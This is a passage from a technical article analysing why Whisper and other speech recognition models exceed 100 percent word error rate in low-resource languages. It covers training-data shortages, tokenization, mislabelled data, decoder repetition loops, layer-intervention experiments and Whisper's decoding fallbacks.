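| Mongolian | 110.5 percent | none | 79 | 1.0 |
| Assamese | 106.2 percent | none | 136 | 5.4 |
| Georgian | 105.0 percent | 0.6 | 40 | 2.4 |
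| Bengali | 104.1 percent | 1.3 | 1,988 | 13.2 |
| Somali | 102.9 percent | none | 21 | 0.7 |
| Gujarati | 102.7 percent | 0.3 | 208 | 16.2 |
| Punjabi | 102.4 percent | 0.8 | 117 | 15.7 |
| Lao | 101.5 percent | 0.1 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Malayalam | 100.7 percent | 0.5 | 892 | 16.7 |

The figures for Burmese and Lao are in effect character error rates, because of the spaces added between letters before scoring.

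Of the 81 languages with a score, 26 had at most 1.3 hours of transcribed speech, and 13 of those had word error rates above 100 percent. None of the other 55 did. This cutoff depends on how the text is normalized. When a blogger rescored Whisper-medium and kept the vowel signs, Kannada and Telugu, which had 3.8 and 4.3 hours, also went above 100 percent.

Six of the 13 languages had no transcribed speech in the training data. The formula that Radford and colleagues fitted uses the logarithm of the amount of training data, and zero has no logarithm, so the formula doesn't apply to these languages.

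The amount of training data alone does not explain how far a WER rises above 100 percent. All the original sizes of Whisper share one training set, yet their WER on Sindhi ranges from 103.9 percent for base to 177.9 percent for the first large model. On Amharic, small scored 120.2 percent and medium 229.3 percent. A shortage of data can explain why a model gets few words right, but the amount of extra text it writes must also depend on something else.

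Large-v2 gets a translation BLEU of 11 or more in five of the 13 languages, namely Malayalam, Gujarati, Punjabi, Bengali and Lao. Its 16.7 for Malayalam isn't far below its 18.4 for Chinese, which it transcribes with an error rate of 14.7 percent. The model can evidently capture much of the meaning of Malayalam speech in translation but can't transcribe it. *Vividh-ASR*, a post about speech recognition for Indian languages, attributes such failures partly to a near-absence of Indic data in Whisper's training. Indic transcripts were nearly absent, but the training set contained more than 8,000 hours of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam speech with English translations.

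For the other eight languages, the BLEU is below 6, and large-v2 can neither transcribe nor translate them.

Later versions have improved some of these scores, but word error rates for some languages are still above 100 percent. In tests by Azeemi and colleagues, large-v3 lowered the rate for Punjabi to 85.3 percent, but the rate for Sindhi was still 103.0 percent. Olufemi and colleagues found rates of 117.3 percent for Amharic and 110.8 percent for Shona. These tests didn't use the FLEURS recordings, so the scores don't show exactly how much has changed since large-v2.

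### One language, two amounts of data

A comparison of two models on the same language removes many of the differences between languages. Kashiwagi, Futami and colleagues (2025), in *Whale*, provide one. Whale is a model from Sony with 250,000 hours of training data in 144 languages, and its mix of languages differs from Whisper's. These are some of the results on FLEURS:

| Language | Whisper's hours | Whale's hours | WER of Whisper-large-v3 | WER of Whale |
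|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | about 8,000 | 19 | 14.1 percent | 70.9 percent |
| Welsh | 73 | 19 | 27.9 percent | 41.2 percent |
| Swahili | 5.4 | 75 | 34.5 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 19 | 38.0 percent | 15.1 percent |
| Pashto | none | 17 | 89.0 percent | 44.1 percent |

In 14 of the 15 languages that Kashiwagi and colleagues list, the model trained on more hours of transcribed speech had the lower error rate. The exception was Japanese, and they suspect that their Japanese recordings, mostly read speech, were too different from the test data.

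The comparison has two weaknesses. The hours for Whisper are from the original training set, but large-v3 was trained on far more audio. Whale's training data also included FLEURS, which gives it an advantage on this test. Whale still did poorly in Korean despite that advantage, so the amount of data probably matters a great deal within a language too. But hours don't fully explain Whale's results. It had 19 hours each of Korean and Telugu, and its WER was almost five times as high in Korean.

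### Help from related languages

*Learn and Don't Forget* (Qian, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper large-v3 on six languages that have no Whisper language token, picked at random from the 19 such languages in FLEURS. If only transcribed speech in the language itself mattered, a model should fail completely on languages for which it had none. For each of the six, the table also lists a related language that Whisper supports and the hours of that language in the original training set.

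| Language | WER | CER | A supported relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 47.5 percent | 13.5 percent | Spanish (11,100 hours) |
| Cebuano | 72.9 percent | 47.7 percent | Tagalog (75 hours) |
| Kyrgyz | 87.4 percent | 50.0 percent | Kazakh (12 hours) |
| Kabuverdianu | 87.8 percent | 35.2 percent | Portuguese (8,573 hours) |
| Irish | 110.4 percent | 78.8 percent | Welsh (73 hours) |
| Sorani Kurdish | 110.8 percent | 38.6 percent | Persian (24 hours) |

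Asturian, from northern Spain, is so close to Spanish that large-v3 got most of its letters right. The model did much better on Asturian than on Pashto, even though Pashto has a language token and Asturian does not. Kabuverdianu, the Portuguese-based creole of Cape Verde, is spelled less like Portuguese than Asturian is like Spanish, which may explain its high WER and moderate CER. Irish and Sorani Kurdish have nearly the same WER, but only the Irish output had most of its characters wrong.

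Qian and colleagues tried several language tokens on the Irish recordings. The WER was 110.4 percent with the English token, 108.0 with Welsh, 107.3 with Spanish and 90.1 with Occitan. Welsh is the closest of the four to Irish, so a user who picked the nearest relative would have missed the best setting. Changing the token brought the WER below 100 percent without any extra training data.

The effect of related languages also appears in recordings of South African preschool children telling stories. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) reports that Whisper-medium, before fine-tuning, had a WER of 88.1 percent on Afrikaans and 105.6 percent on isiXhosa. Whisper's training data included only 4.1 hours of Afrikaans, but it had thousands of hours of the related languages Dutch and German, and nothing closely related to isiXhosa.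 Children's speech accounts for part of both error rates, since the same model had a WER of 44.9 percent on Afrikaans in FLEURS.

Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the languages with a worse score than their hours predict have their own script and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. They name Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean. Hebrew stands out against languages with about as much data:

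| Language | Transcribed hours | WER of large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 697 | 8.6 percent |
| Vietnamese | 691 | 10.3 percent |
| Arabic | 739 | 16.0 percent |
| Hebrew | 688 | 27.1 percent |

Distance from Indo-European can't fully explain the scores, because Vietnamese isn't Indo-European either. Arabic and Hebrew are related, and both are usually written without short vowels, yet their scores are far apart.

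Telugu's result is even harder to explain. Large-v2 had a word error rate of 99.0 percent on Telugu with 4.3 hours of transcribed training speech, but 37.0 percent on Kannada with 3.8 hours. The two languages belong to the same family and have closely related scripts, and Telugu also had ten times as much translated speech. Large-v3 then reached 38.0 percent on Telugu, so the failure was probably specific to large-v2 rather than a lasting difficulty with the language.

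Maori is an outlier in the other direction. The breakdown lists no transcribed Maori, but large-v2 had a WER of only 38.5 percent. Radford and colleagues don't discuss this result. Maori has few sounds and a very regular spelling in Latin letters, which may allow a model to spell it approximately from sound alone.

### Three letters, up to nine tokens

Radford and colleagues suggest the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as another possible cause. Whisper's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes. OpenAI built the rest of the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of text into a new token. Common words in well-represented languages therefore end up as one token, while rare letters stay split into several tokens.

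The Amharic word ሰላም (*selam*, "peace") has three letters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, each takes three bytes, written here in hexadecimal notation:

| Letter | Sound | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ሰ | se | E1 88 B0 |
| ላ | la | E1 88 8B |
| ም | m | E1 88 9D |

The decoder needs nine steps to write the word if the vocabulary has no merged tokens for this script, and six if it has one for the byte pair E1 88, which begins all three letters. The English word "peace" can be a single token.

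The decoder can make a mistake at each step. If it had a 95 percent chance of picking the right token each time, independently of the other steps, it would get a nine-token word right only 63 percent of the time. A wrong byte can also turn one letter into another or leave an incomplete character.

Nobody has shown how much of Whisper's error comes from this fragmentation. Telugu and Kannada letters also take three bytes each, and Kannada did reasonably well. Large-v3 scored much better on Telugu than large-v2 with the same text tokens. Fragmentation probably makes a language harder to learn from little data, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning the language.

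### Mislabelled and romanized data

Hours of training data are a poor measure if the recordings are in another language. The clearest case is Welsh, which had 8,263 hours of translation data, the fourth most of any language and more than French or Spanish, but a BLEU score of only 13.0. Most of the translation recordings labeled Welsh were in English. Radford and colleagues suspect that such errors are one reason the squared correlation between hours and translation quality is 0.24, compared with 0.83 for transcription.

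The transcribed data was better protected against language mismatches, because OpenAI filtered out clips whose audio and text appeared to be in different languages. Large-v2's training data included 73 hours of transcribed Welsh, and its WER on Welsh was 33.0 percent, which is unremarkable for that amount of data.

Mislabelling may be worse in languages that the detectors had little training data for. Whisper scored a BLEU of 1.8 on Shona with 279 hours of translated speech, and 20.2 on Occitan with 49 hours. Occitan benefits from its similarity to French and Spanish, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Shona data was bad. Some languages have so little transcription data that a few wrong clips would matter. Lao has six minutes, which fill about a dozen of Whisper's 30-second windows.

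*Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) reports that Whisper wrote Uyghur and Tibetan in Latin letters, and suggests that OpenAI's training text may have included romanized versions of both languages. But OpenAI's breakdown of the training data lists no transcribed speech in either language, so the model may never have learned to produce Tibetan letters.

Even careful collectors make labelling errors. Keren and colleagues commissioned recordings for Omnilingual ASR and asked speakers from a second supplier to check samples in 206 languages. The speakers found wrong language codes in 20 of the languages, along with other serious problems, such as transcripts that didn't match the recording or were in the wrong writing system.

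### The decoder's other candidates

WER records only the text that a model finally writes. *Beyond WER* looks at the alternatives. The researchers had large-v2 transcribe ten minutes of Common Voice in each of 20 languages, with the correct language token. They then ran the decoder along its own transcript again and recorded the 50 most probable tokens at every step. From these lists they calculated four measures:

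- **Rank.** The average position of the correct token in the list, with 51 for a token that is missing from it.
- **Confidence.** The average probability of the token that the model chose.
- **Entropy.** The uncertainty at each step, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. It is zero if one candidate has all the probability and 1 bit if two candidates share it equally.
- **Diversity.** The number of different tokens among the lower-ranked candidates, divided by the total number of those candidates.

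In languages with more hours of training data, the correct token ranked higher, the model was more confident, the entropy was lower and the alternatives were more varied. When a language has little data, the decoder tends to spread its probability over many tokens and repeatedly produce the same alternatives.

The ranks of the correct tokens partly reflect earlier mistakes. In one Turkish example, the speaker says "Silahlar" ("weapons") and Whisper outputs "Selamun Aleykum", a greeting. The correct first token, "Sil", was the top candidate, but beam search chose "S". The next two correct tokens ranked fifth and seventh, which is unsurprising because they no longer fit the text so far. A language with more errors will therefore have worse ranks even if the decoder has learned its tokens equally well. Estonian and Azerbaijani didn't have the lowest WERs, even though their correct tokens ranked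 very well.

The study also compared the decoder's candidate tokens in each language. The Romance languages resembled each other, as expected. Welsh, Basque, Lithuanian and Latvian also resembled each other, which the researchers take as a sign that the decoder falls back on generic patterns when data is scarce. But Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related, so only the similarities involving Welsh or Basque need such an explanation.

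None of the study's 20 languages comes near the worst cases. Basque has the least training data, at 21 hours. All 20 use the Latin alphabet because the researchers left out other scripts after a pilot test in which Whisper often wrote Amharic and Tibetan in Latin letters. The trend suggests the decoder would be very uncertain in Amharic, but a decoder stuck in a loop could behave quite differently, and the study has no data on that.

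### How MMS and Omnilingual ASR reached more than a thousand languages

Meta's researchers got around the shortage of captioned videos by training MMS on recordings of the New Testament, which exist in more than a thousand languages (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*). Each recording was a whole chapter, up to 43 minutes long, so the researchers first had to match each stretch of audio to its words.

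1. They trained an alignment model on 8,000 hours of existing data in 127 languages. To make one model work for every script, they converted all the text to Latin letters.
2. With this model they matched each chapter to its text and cut it into verses of about 12 seconds.
3. They trained a second alignment model on the matches in which the first was most confident, and aligned everything again.
4. For each language, they trained a recognizer on half of the verses, had it transcribe the other half, and threw out verses whose transcripts were too far from the text.

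The MMS training data totaled 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, an average of about 40 hours per language. That is less than a tenth of Whisper's total, but it is divided far more evenly among languages. By the fourth-root formula, increasing a language's training data from half an hour to 40 hours should cut its WER to a third. Pratap and colleagues report that MMS more than halved Whisper's WER across 54 FLEURS languages.

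MMS differs from Whisper in more than its transcribed hours, so its results can't be attributed to the formula alone. Before any training on transcripts, its encoder learned from speech alone through a method called wav2vec 2.0. This method hides stretches of the audio, and the model has to pick the correct description of each hidden piece from a set that also contains wrong ones. This requires no text, so the model can learn from recordings that have no transcript.

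Keren and colleagues used 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech for Omnilingual ASR. To keep languages with more audio from dominating the training data, they sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its share within a data source. Within a source, a language with 1/10,000 as much audio as another is therefore sampled 1/100 as often.

Meta's researchers built the transcribed part of the training data from public datasets, Meta's own and licensed data, and new recordings. For the new recordings, they paid speakers of 348 languages for 3,350 hours of spontaneous answers to questions. They report a total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech in 1,690 languages, but the components in their table add up to 177,700 hours.

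Omnilingual ASR also avoids Whisper's byte problem. Its vocabulary consists of 9,812 whole characters, so *selam* would take three tokens. Users can specify the script along with the language. The largest model's average CER of 6.2 percent on 102 languages suggests that the approach works well for languages with a moderate amount of data.

Transcribed speech now exists for several of the languages on which Whisper fails. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech data, lists 192 hours of Somali, 108 of Amharic and 40 of Shona. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) notes that religious recordings are still among the only speech data available for many smaller languages. Most of the religious recordings in the MMS collection have a single speaker, often a man, and for 38 percent of the languages the only version has background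 music. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing error rates on these clean readings with those on spontaneous speech from many speakers.

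## Repetition loops and the role of the decoder

Whisper models trained on the same data write very different amounts of surplus text. Repetition loops are the most obvious source of the largest surpluses. Olufemi and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Whisper model that correctly transcribed the beginning of a clip in Soga, a language of Uganda, and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times.

### How a loop starts and continues

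No single experiment has followed a loop from start to finish, but findings on Whisper and on text models fit this sequence:

1. The audio gives the decoder little to go on. The recording may be noisy, or the encoder may have learned too little of the language to represent the speech usefully. Several tokens are then about equally probable, and text patterns from training favour one of them.
2. The decoder writes a word or short phrase twice. The text so far now contains a pattern, which makes another copy more probable.
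3. Each new copy strengthens the pattern. Clear audio would break it, because the next sound would favour a different token, but here the audio still favours nothing in particular.
4. Another copy stays more probable than the end token, so the software keeps running the decoder until it reaches the length limit.

In greedy decoding, a repetition loop can continue even if the repeated token is only slightly more probable than the end token. If the repeated token has a probability of 51 percent and the end token has 49 percent at every step, the decoder always picks the repeated token and the transcript never ends by itself.

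The evidence for the third step comes mainly from text models. *LoopGuard* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke loops and recorded which earlier tokens influenced each new one. During a loop, the attention of many parts of the network became fixed on a short repeated stretch near the end of the text.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) report that they saw Whisper produce repetition loops when the audio was noisy, fragmented or unclear, when the speaker switched languages, or when the speech itself was repetitive. If someone said "hey" ten times, Whisper could write it hundreds of times.

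A CTC model can't get into a loop of this kind, because it doesn't read its own output.

### What a full loop does to the error rate

Whisper's decoder has room for 448 tokens of text, but by default OpenAI's code stops after 224 new tokens, according to Mintlify's documentation page *decoding options*.

Suppose a clip has ten words, the loop fills all 224 tokens, and none of the output is right. Ten of the output words count as substitutions and the rest as insertions, so the WER is the number of output words divided by ten.

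| Tokens per looped word | Words in the output | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 2,240 percent |
| 2 | 112 | 1,120 percent |
| 4 | 56 | 560 percent |
| 8 | 28 | 280 percent |

These rates double with a limit of 448 tokens, as in the sample code for large-v3. If the loop contains no spaces, however, the WER is exactly 100 percent, and the loop can be detected only from the CER.

Loops raise WER most on short clips, because the limit doesn't depend on the length of the speech. The 56 looped words that produce a WER of 560 percent on a ten-word clip would produce 200 percent on a 28-word clip.

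Zolkepli shows that a few loops can greatly raise the WER for a whole test set. A version of Whisper fine-tuned for Malay had a WER of 60.7 percent on 4,694 clips of Malaysian speech. Excluding the roughly 1 percent of clips in which a token occurred at least six times in a row lowered the WER to 33.9 percent. If the clips were about equally long, the looping ones had an average WER of about 2,700 percent.

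Loops can't account for every score above 100 percent. Diack and colleagues classed only 1.7 percent of large-v3's Malagasy transcripts as repetition, yet the WER was 134 percent. Their clips typically last 16 to 21 seconds. In a 30-word clip, a loop of 224 one-token words would give a WER of about 750 percent. Loops in 1.7 percent of such clips would add about 11 points to the overall WER, about a third of the 34 points above 100. Most of the surplus words must have come from other invented text.

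### Whisper-medium on Pashto

Rahman attributes Whisper-medium's WER of 461.2 percent on the Pashto part of Common Voice to repetition loops. In one pattern, the decoder switches to a language with more training data, such as Persian, and repeats a short phrase. The CER of 428.2 percent confirms that the extra output is real text.

Rahman also cites two indirect signs of looping from the tests, and both are weaker than they look. The first is that a program couldn't assign 59.6 percent of the model's FLEURS transcripts to any script, the highest share for any Whisper version. But a loop of a Persian phrase would count as Arabic script, so some loops fall outside this group. The group may also include garbage that doesn't repeat, like some of the output Azeemi and colleagues found.

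The other sign of looping is Whisper-medium's slow speed. It needed 0.707 seconds of computing for each second of audio, nearly five times as long as MMS. Looping slows a model because the decoder runs once for every token, but autoregressive models are often slower than CTC models even when they work properly. Olufemi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned autoregressive version of Omnilingual ASR took about 17 times as long as the CTC version on a single processor thread, even though it almost never looped. Comparing Whisper-medium with Whisper-small or large-v3 would better test whether it was unusually slow.

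The WER doesn't show how many clips looped either. Suppose every clip had ten words, every loop filled 224 tokens, and the clips without a loop scored 100 percent. An overall WER of 461 percent would then mean that about 17 percent of the clips looped if each looped word took one token, but nearly 80 percent if each took four. Loops are still the most likely explanation for the score, since few other failures produce that much text.

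Rahman also counts the model's few empty or nearly empty transcripts as a looping pattern, although they contain no loop.

### Speech that really repeats

Zolkepli built a test from repetitive audio, which can trigger loops. Each of the 1,440 clips contains a unit of speech repeated a known number of times, and the score is the number of repeats written divided by the number spoken. The 95th percentile was 1.00 for large-v3, so in at least 95 percent of the clips it wrote no more repeats than the speaker had said. For large-v3-turbo it was 18.3, so a word spoken five times could appear more than 90 times in turbo's worst transcripts.

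A similar difference appears in ordinary speech. On 20 FLEURS clips in each of 58 languages, turbo wrote a token at least six times in a row in 4.7 percent of clips, and large-v3 did so in 0.9 percent. The median character error rate across languages was nearly the same, at 7.8 percent for turbo and 7.5 percent for large-v3. The mean was 51.1 percent for turbo and 30.5 percent for large-v3, so turbo's additional errors were concentrated in the languages where it did badly.

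Turbo has four decoder layers, compared with 32 in large-v3, so the comparison suggests that the decoder is responsible for the difference, although turbo's further training may also have contributed. However, a deeper decoder isn't always safer. On Pashto, Whisper-medium (24 decoder layers) did far worse than Whisper-small (12).

A 95th percentile of 1.00 also doesn't mean that large-v3 transcribes the right number of repeats, because it doesn't measure missing ones. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, joined a known number of copies of short recordings with quarter-second pauses. Large-v3 transcribed only a quarter of the repeats when there were four or eight, and it returned no transcript for 16 or 32. A CTC model given the same audio transcribed the right number.

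The study attributes the missing repeats to Whisper's language model, which makes another identical word unlikely and an early end more likely. The patterns a decoder learned from text can thus suppress repetition as well as prolong it into a loop, and nobody has established what determines which happens.

### The decoder or the training data

Rahman calls the loops "structural failures of the autoregressive decoder" and argues that a better representation of Pashto in the encoder would not remove them. The Pashto benchmark can't test this, because it compares finished models that differ in training data, size and encoder as well as decoder.

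An experiment that changed only the decoding gives Rahman's view some support. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) examined speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles. On one set of clips averaging 2.4 seconds, Whisper-small had a CER of 103.57 percent with a limit of 200 tokens. Blocking repeated phrases, using beam search and matching the token limit to the clip length lowered the CER by 26 points. The model's weights did not change, so decoding had caused the errors that disappeared. Preventing repetition could not fix the remaining CER of about 78 percent.

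Other results are hard to explain by the decoder alone. Whisper uses the same decoder for Spanish and Amharic but rarely loops in Spanish. SeamlessM4T, which is also autoregressive, did far better than Whisper-medium on the Pashto clips from Common Voice. Fine-tuning Whisper-base on Pashto lowered its word error rate on those clips from 171.4 to 35.0 percent without changing the type of decoder.

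The training-data explanation has its own gap, since it can't account for the large differences between Whisper models trained on the same data.

### WaxalNet's comparison of decoders

Olufemi and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations in their WaxalNet benchmark, which uses the same collection of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages as the Malagasy examples. They scored 39,354 test clips of 1.5 to 40 seconds, with the same text normalization for every model. For the two slowest models, they used a random sample of 500 clips per language.

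The researchers first tested models that had not been trained on this collection. Whisper-large-v3 has language tokens for only four of the 19 languages, and they set the correct token each time. The table compares it with MMS and two versions of Omnilingual ASR, one with 1 billion parameters and a CTC decoder and the other with 7 billion and an autoregressive decoder. All figures are WER in percent.

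| Language | Whisper-large-v3 | MMS (CTC) | Omnilingual 1B (CTC) | Omnilingual 7B (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 117.3 | 50.5 | 43.2 | 34.1 |
| Shona | 110.8 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 25.4 |
| Malagasy | 100.8 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 21.8 |
| Lingala | 78.4 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 35.3 |

On FLEURS, where people read aloud, Whisper's word error rate was 164.1 percent on Amharic, 115.3 on Shona and 73.1 on Lingala. Spontaneous speech is therefore not the main reason for its poor results.

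Across all 19 languages, the autoregressive Omnilingual model had an average WER of 52.3 percent and the CTC model 63.5 percent. Both did worst on Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, with WERs of 85.2 and 92.7 percent. Neither exceeded 100 percent on any language, so an autoregressive decoder doesn't necessarily produce WERs as high as Whisper's.

But Omnilingual ASR's earlier training included all 19 languages, so its results show how such a decoder behaves when the model has learned some of the language, while Whisper's problem arises when the model has learned very little. SeamlessM4T, which supports five of the languages, scored 27.7 percent on Luganda but 106.9 percent on Oromo and 114.2 percent on Fula. Whisper is therefore not the only model that produces excess text, though only autoregressive models exceeded 100 percent in these tests.

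For a fairer comparison, Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned Omnilingual ASR's smaller encoder, with 300 million parameters, on each language with each type of decoder. Both versions started from the same pretrained encoder, so differences in earlier encoder training couldn't affect the result. The autoregressive version averaged a WER of 31.5 percent and the CTC version 35.0 percent. The autoregressive version had the lower WER on 18 of the 19 languages, and the difference was statistically significant on 16. The CTC version was better only on Fula, by 1.3 points.

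The shared encoder also changed the conclusion that a comparison of separate models would have suggested. The researchers had fine-tuned a small MMS model and Whisper-small too, and these are the average WERs in percent by language family:

| Language family | MMS (CTC) | Whisper-small (autoregressive) | Omnilingual CTC | Omnilingual autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bantu (6 languages) | 34.8 | 40.9 | 32.5 | 30.3 |
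| Afro-Asiatic (5) | 35.3 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| Kwa and Gur (5) | 40.8 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 37.3 |
| Other (3) | 33.0 | 35.2 | 30.3 | 27.9 |

When MMS is compared with Whisper, CTC seems to suit Bantu languages and autoregressive decoding seems to suit Afro-Asiatic ones. This pattern disappears when the decoders share an encoder. Olufemi and colleagues conclude that differences in pretraining and model setup explain the pattern better than the type of decoder does. Such differences could also affect Rahman's comparison of Whisper with MMS on Pashto.

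The experiment still doesn't completely isolate the decoder's effect. The autoregressive decoder adds 1.3 billion parameters to an encoder of 300 million, so its advantage may come partly from size. The two versions also used different learning rates, and the researchers trained each only once.

More importantly for loops, every language had at least 25 hours of fine-tuning data, so the experiment shows that autoregressive decoding can be more accurate when the model has learned the language, but not whether an autoregressive decoder produces more surplus text than CTC when the model hasn't. After fine-tuning, loops occurred in 0.01 percent of the autoregressive version's transcripts and 0.6 percent of Whisper-small's.

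Another WaxalNet experiment is closer to the situation in which Whisper fails. The researchers fine-tuned autoregressive models on 18 of the languages and tested them on the one left out. Omnilingual ASR, whose earlier training included the held-out language, scored between 59.6 and 96.7 percent on seven languages. Whisper-small, tested on three languages for which it has no token, scored 84.1 percent on Luganda, 102.0 on Ewe and 132.0 on Fula. Both models generate text one token at a time, but only the one without earlier training in the language exceeded 100 percent. This supports the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in other ways.

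### Where the connection to the audio breaks

Researchers can also alter a model's internals to see which changes make it loop. Sayed and colleagues did this with two English models, one with a CTC decoder and one with a transducer decoder. A transducer moves through the audio slice by slice, as CTC does, but it also feeds its previous output into a small network called the predictor, which makes it autoregressive.

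The researchers skipped one encoder layer at a time and transcribed 200 clips in each of seven recording conditions. Skipping a middle layer raised the WER by 1 to 7 points, while skipping the last layer raised it by an average of 101 points in the CTC model and 92 in the transducer. They then had a language model classify a sample of the damaged transcripts. Of those from the CTC model, 87 percent were garbled fragments, some with traces of the speech, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". Of those from the transducer, 98 percent were repetition.

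This fits an explanation in which the failure begins in the encoder and the decoder determines its form. But the two models were trained separately, so other differences may have contributed. None of the 354 sampled transcripts, some of which came from other interventions, contained fluent invented text. Damage to the last layer therefore doesn't explain sentences like those Whisper produced for Malagasy speech.

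The same experiment showed that a model can produce far too much text even without feedback from its earlier words. When Sayed and colleagues replaced the predictor's output with zeros, the transducer lost its record of what it had already written, and its WER rose to about 3,000 percent. A damaged CTC model can also have a WER well above 100 percent. When the researchers fed the output of earlier encoder layers directly into the CTC decoder, the WER was between 108 and 515 percent.

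**The encoder's last layers in Whisper.** Glazer and colleagues ran a similar test on large-v3. They passed the output of each of the 32 encoder layers straight to the unchanged decoder, using 400 clips in English, Spanish and Chinese:

- From the early layers, the decoder wrote mostly nothing or single punctuation marks.
- From about layer 20 to layer 27, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began like the speech and then departed from it. One speaker said "Yes, I need repose", and the output was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."
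- From layer 27 to layer 30, it often fell into loops, which affected about 60 percent of the clips.
- From the last two layers, it wrote normal transcripts.

The decoder was the same throughout, so a change in the quality of its input was enough to turn a good transcript into a loop. Loops were most common when the encoder had nearly finished processing the audio, which suggests that they arise more from partial information about the speech than from none. An encoder with little training in Pashto might produce similarly partial information. This is only an analogy, because Whisper handles all three test languages well and its decoder never received half-processed audio in training.

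The decoder uses cross-attention to read the encoder's output and self-attention to read the text it has already written. If that text alone is enough to keep a loop going, as in the text models in *LoopGuard*, changing self-attention should stop the loop. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese clips prone to loops. They worked through the decoder one layer at a time, either replacing one component's output with values recorded from clean, non-repetitive audio or setting it to zero.

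Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 stopped 76 percent of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13 percent. Changing just one of layer 18's 20 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, reduced repetition by 78.1 percent. Changes to self-attention had no measurable effect.

In Whisper, a loop therefore seems to depend on how the decoder attends to the audio. The repeated text may direct cross-attention back to the same place in the recording, so that the decoder receives the same information and outputs the same word again. The experiment doesn't test this directly. It also doesn't rule out a role for self-attention, because changing one layer would have little effect if many layers carry the same information about the repeated text.

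Self-attention matters more when Whisper writes text for audio that contains no speech. *Calm-Whisper* tested large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds without speech. The model produced text for 99.97 percent of them, compared with 13.52 percent for a CTC model. Most of these outputs were short, and 55.2 percent were just "so". Switching off three of the 20 self-attention heads in every decoder layer lowered the rate to 24.10 percent. It also raised the WER on clear English audiobooks from 2.12 to 3.57 percent, so those heads also help transcribe speech.

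The "three heads" often said to cause over 75 percent of these hallucinations are actually 96 heads. The study switched off heads with the same three numbers in all 32 layers, although the numbering is arbitrary from one layer to the next. Switching off a fourth head per layer raised the hallucination rate slightly, to 28.91 percent. The heads evidently depend on each other, so the effect of removing them can't be neatly divided among individual heads.

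The encoder also plays a part in this failure. Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's hallucinations on non-speech audio by changing only the encoder's internal values. Glazer and colleagues found language patterns in the encoder as well as the decoder. They synthesized 700 English sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" in place of "white rice", and Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Disrupting a part of the encoder with values from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those cases, and disrupting a part of the decoder did so in 126. The researchers tried many parts of the network, so some of these corrections may be due to chance.

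Systems that attach a speech encoder to a ready-made language model offer another way to study the decoder's influence. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when such a system produced an invented word, nearly all its attention was on the text rather than the audio. They then added layers that process the audio separately and compared language models of three sizes. With the largest, the WER on clear English fell from 6.58 to 4.69 percent, but the hallucination rate rose from 8.69 to 12.76 percent.

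These hallucination rates can't be shares of the reference words, even though the paper defines them that way, because the smallest version's insertions came to only 0.74 percent of those words. The trend still suggests that a stronger language model can improve accuracy while increasing hallucinated text. In Whisper, however, cutting the decoder from 32 layers to four increased repetition loops, so a smaller decoder does not reliably prevent surplus text.

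## Limits and filters applied during decoding

OpenAI released Whisper with a program that checks each transcript, decodes doubtful windows of audio again and discards some text. Rahman and Zolkepli both tested the models without the repeat decoding, so some of the worst published error rates come from tests with Whisper's safeguards partly off.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

Radford and colleagues describe the procedure for long recordings. For each 30-second window, the software works as follows:

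1. It runs beam search with five candidates. At each step it extends all of them, adds up the logarithms of their token probabilities and keeps the five with the highest totals.
2. It calculates the average log probability per token and the compression ratio of the finished text.
3. If the average is below −1 or the ratio is above 2.4, it decodes the window again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The temperature starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.2 to 1.0.
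4. If the no-speech token has a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1, it treats the window as silent and writes nothing.
5. It gives the text to the decoder as context for the next window, provided the temperature was below 0.5.

The software also requires the first time marker to fall within the first second, because the model sometimes skipped the opening words.

Radford and colleagues chose beam search because greedy decoding loops more often. Beam search with five candidates can keep a text that avoids the repeated word through a few less probable steps, and that text can later score highest. But the correct text has to be among the five. *Beyond WER* reports that the correct token is less likely to rank first in languages with less training data, so beam search is less likely to help there.

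An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37 percent. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, an ordinary English sentence averages −0.29, or 75 percent. This check detects transcripts with low token probabilities, but a repetition loop can pass it because the model often assigns a high probability to the next repetition.

### Why compression detects loops

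Compression software replaces a repeated stretch of text with a short instruction to copy what came before. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* quotes the formula from OpenAI's code:

compression ratio = characters in the text / bytes in the compressed text

Seven copies of "emiti", the word that looped in the Soga transcript, have 41 characters, including the spaces between them. The compressed version stores the first copy, a space and one more letter, then a single instruction that covers the other 34 characters. With some fixed overhead, that comes to 17 bytes.

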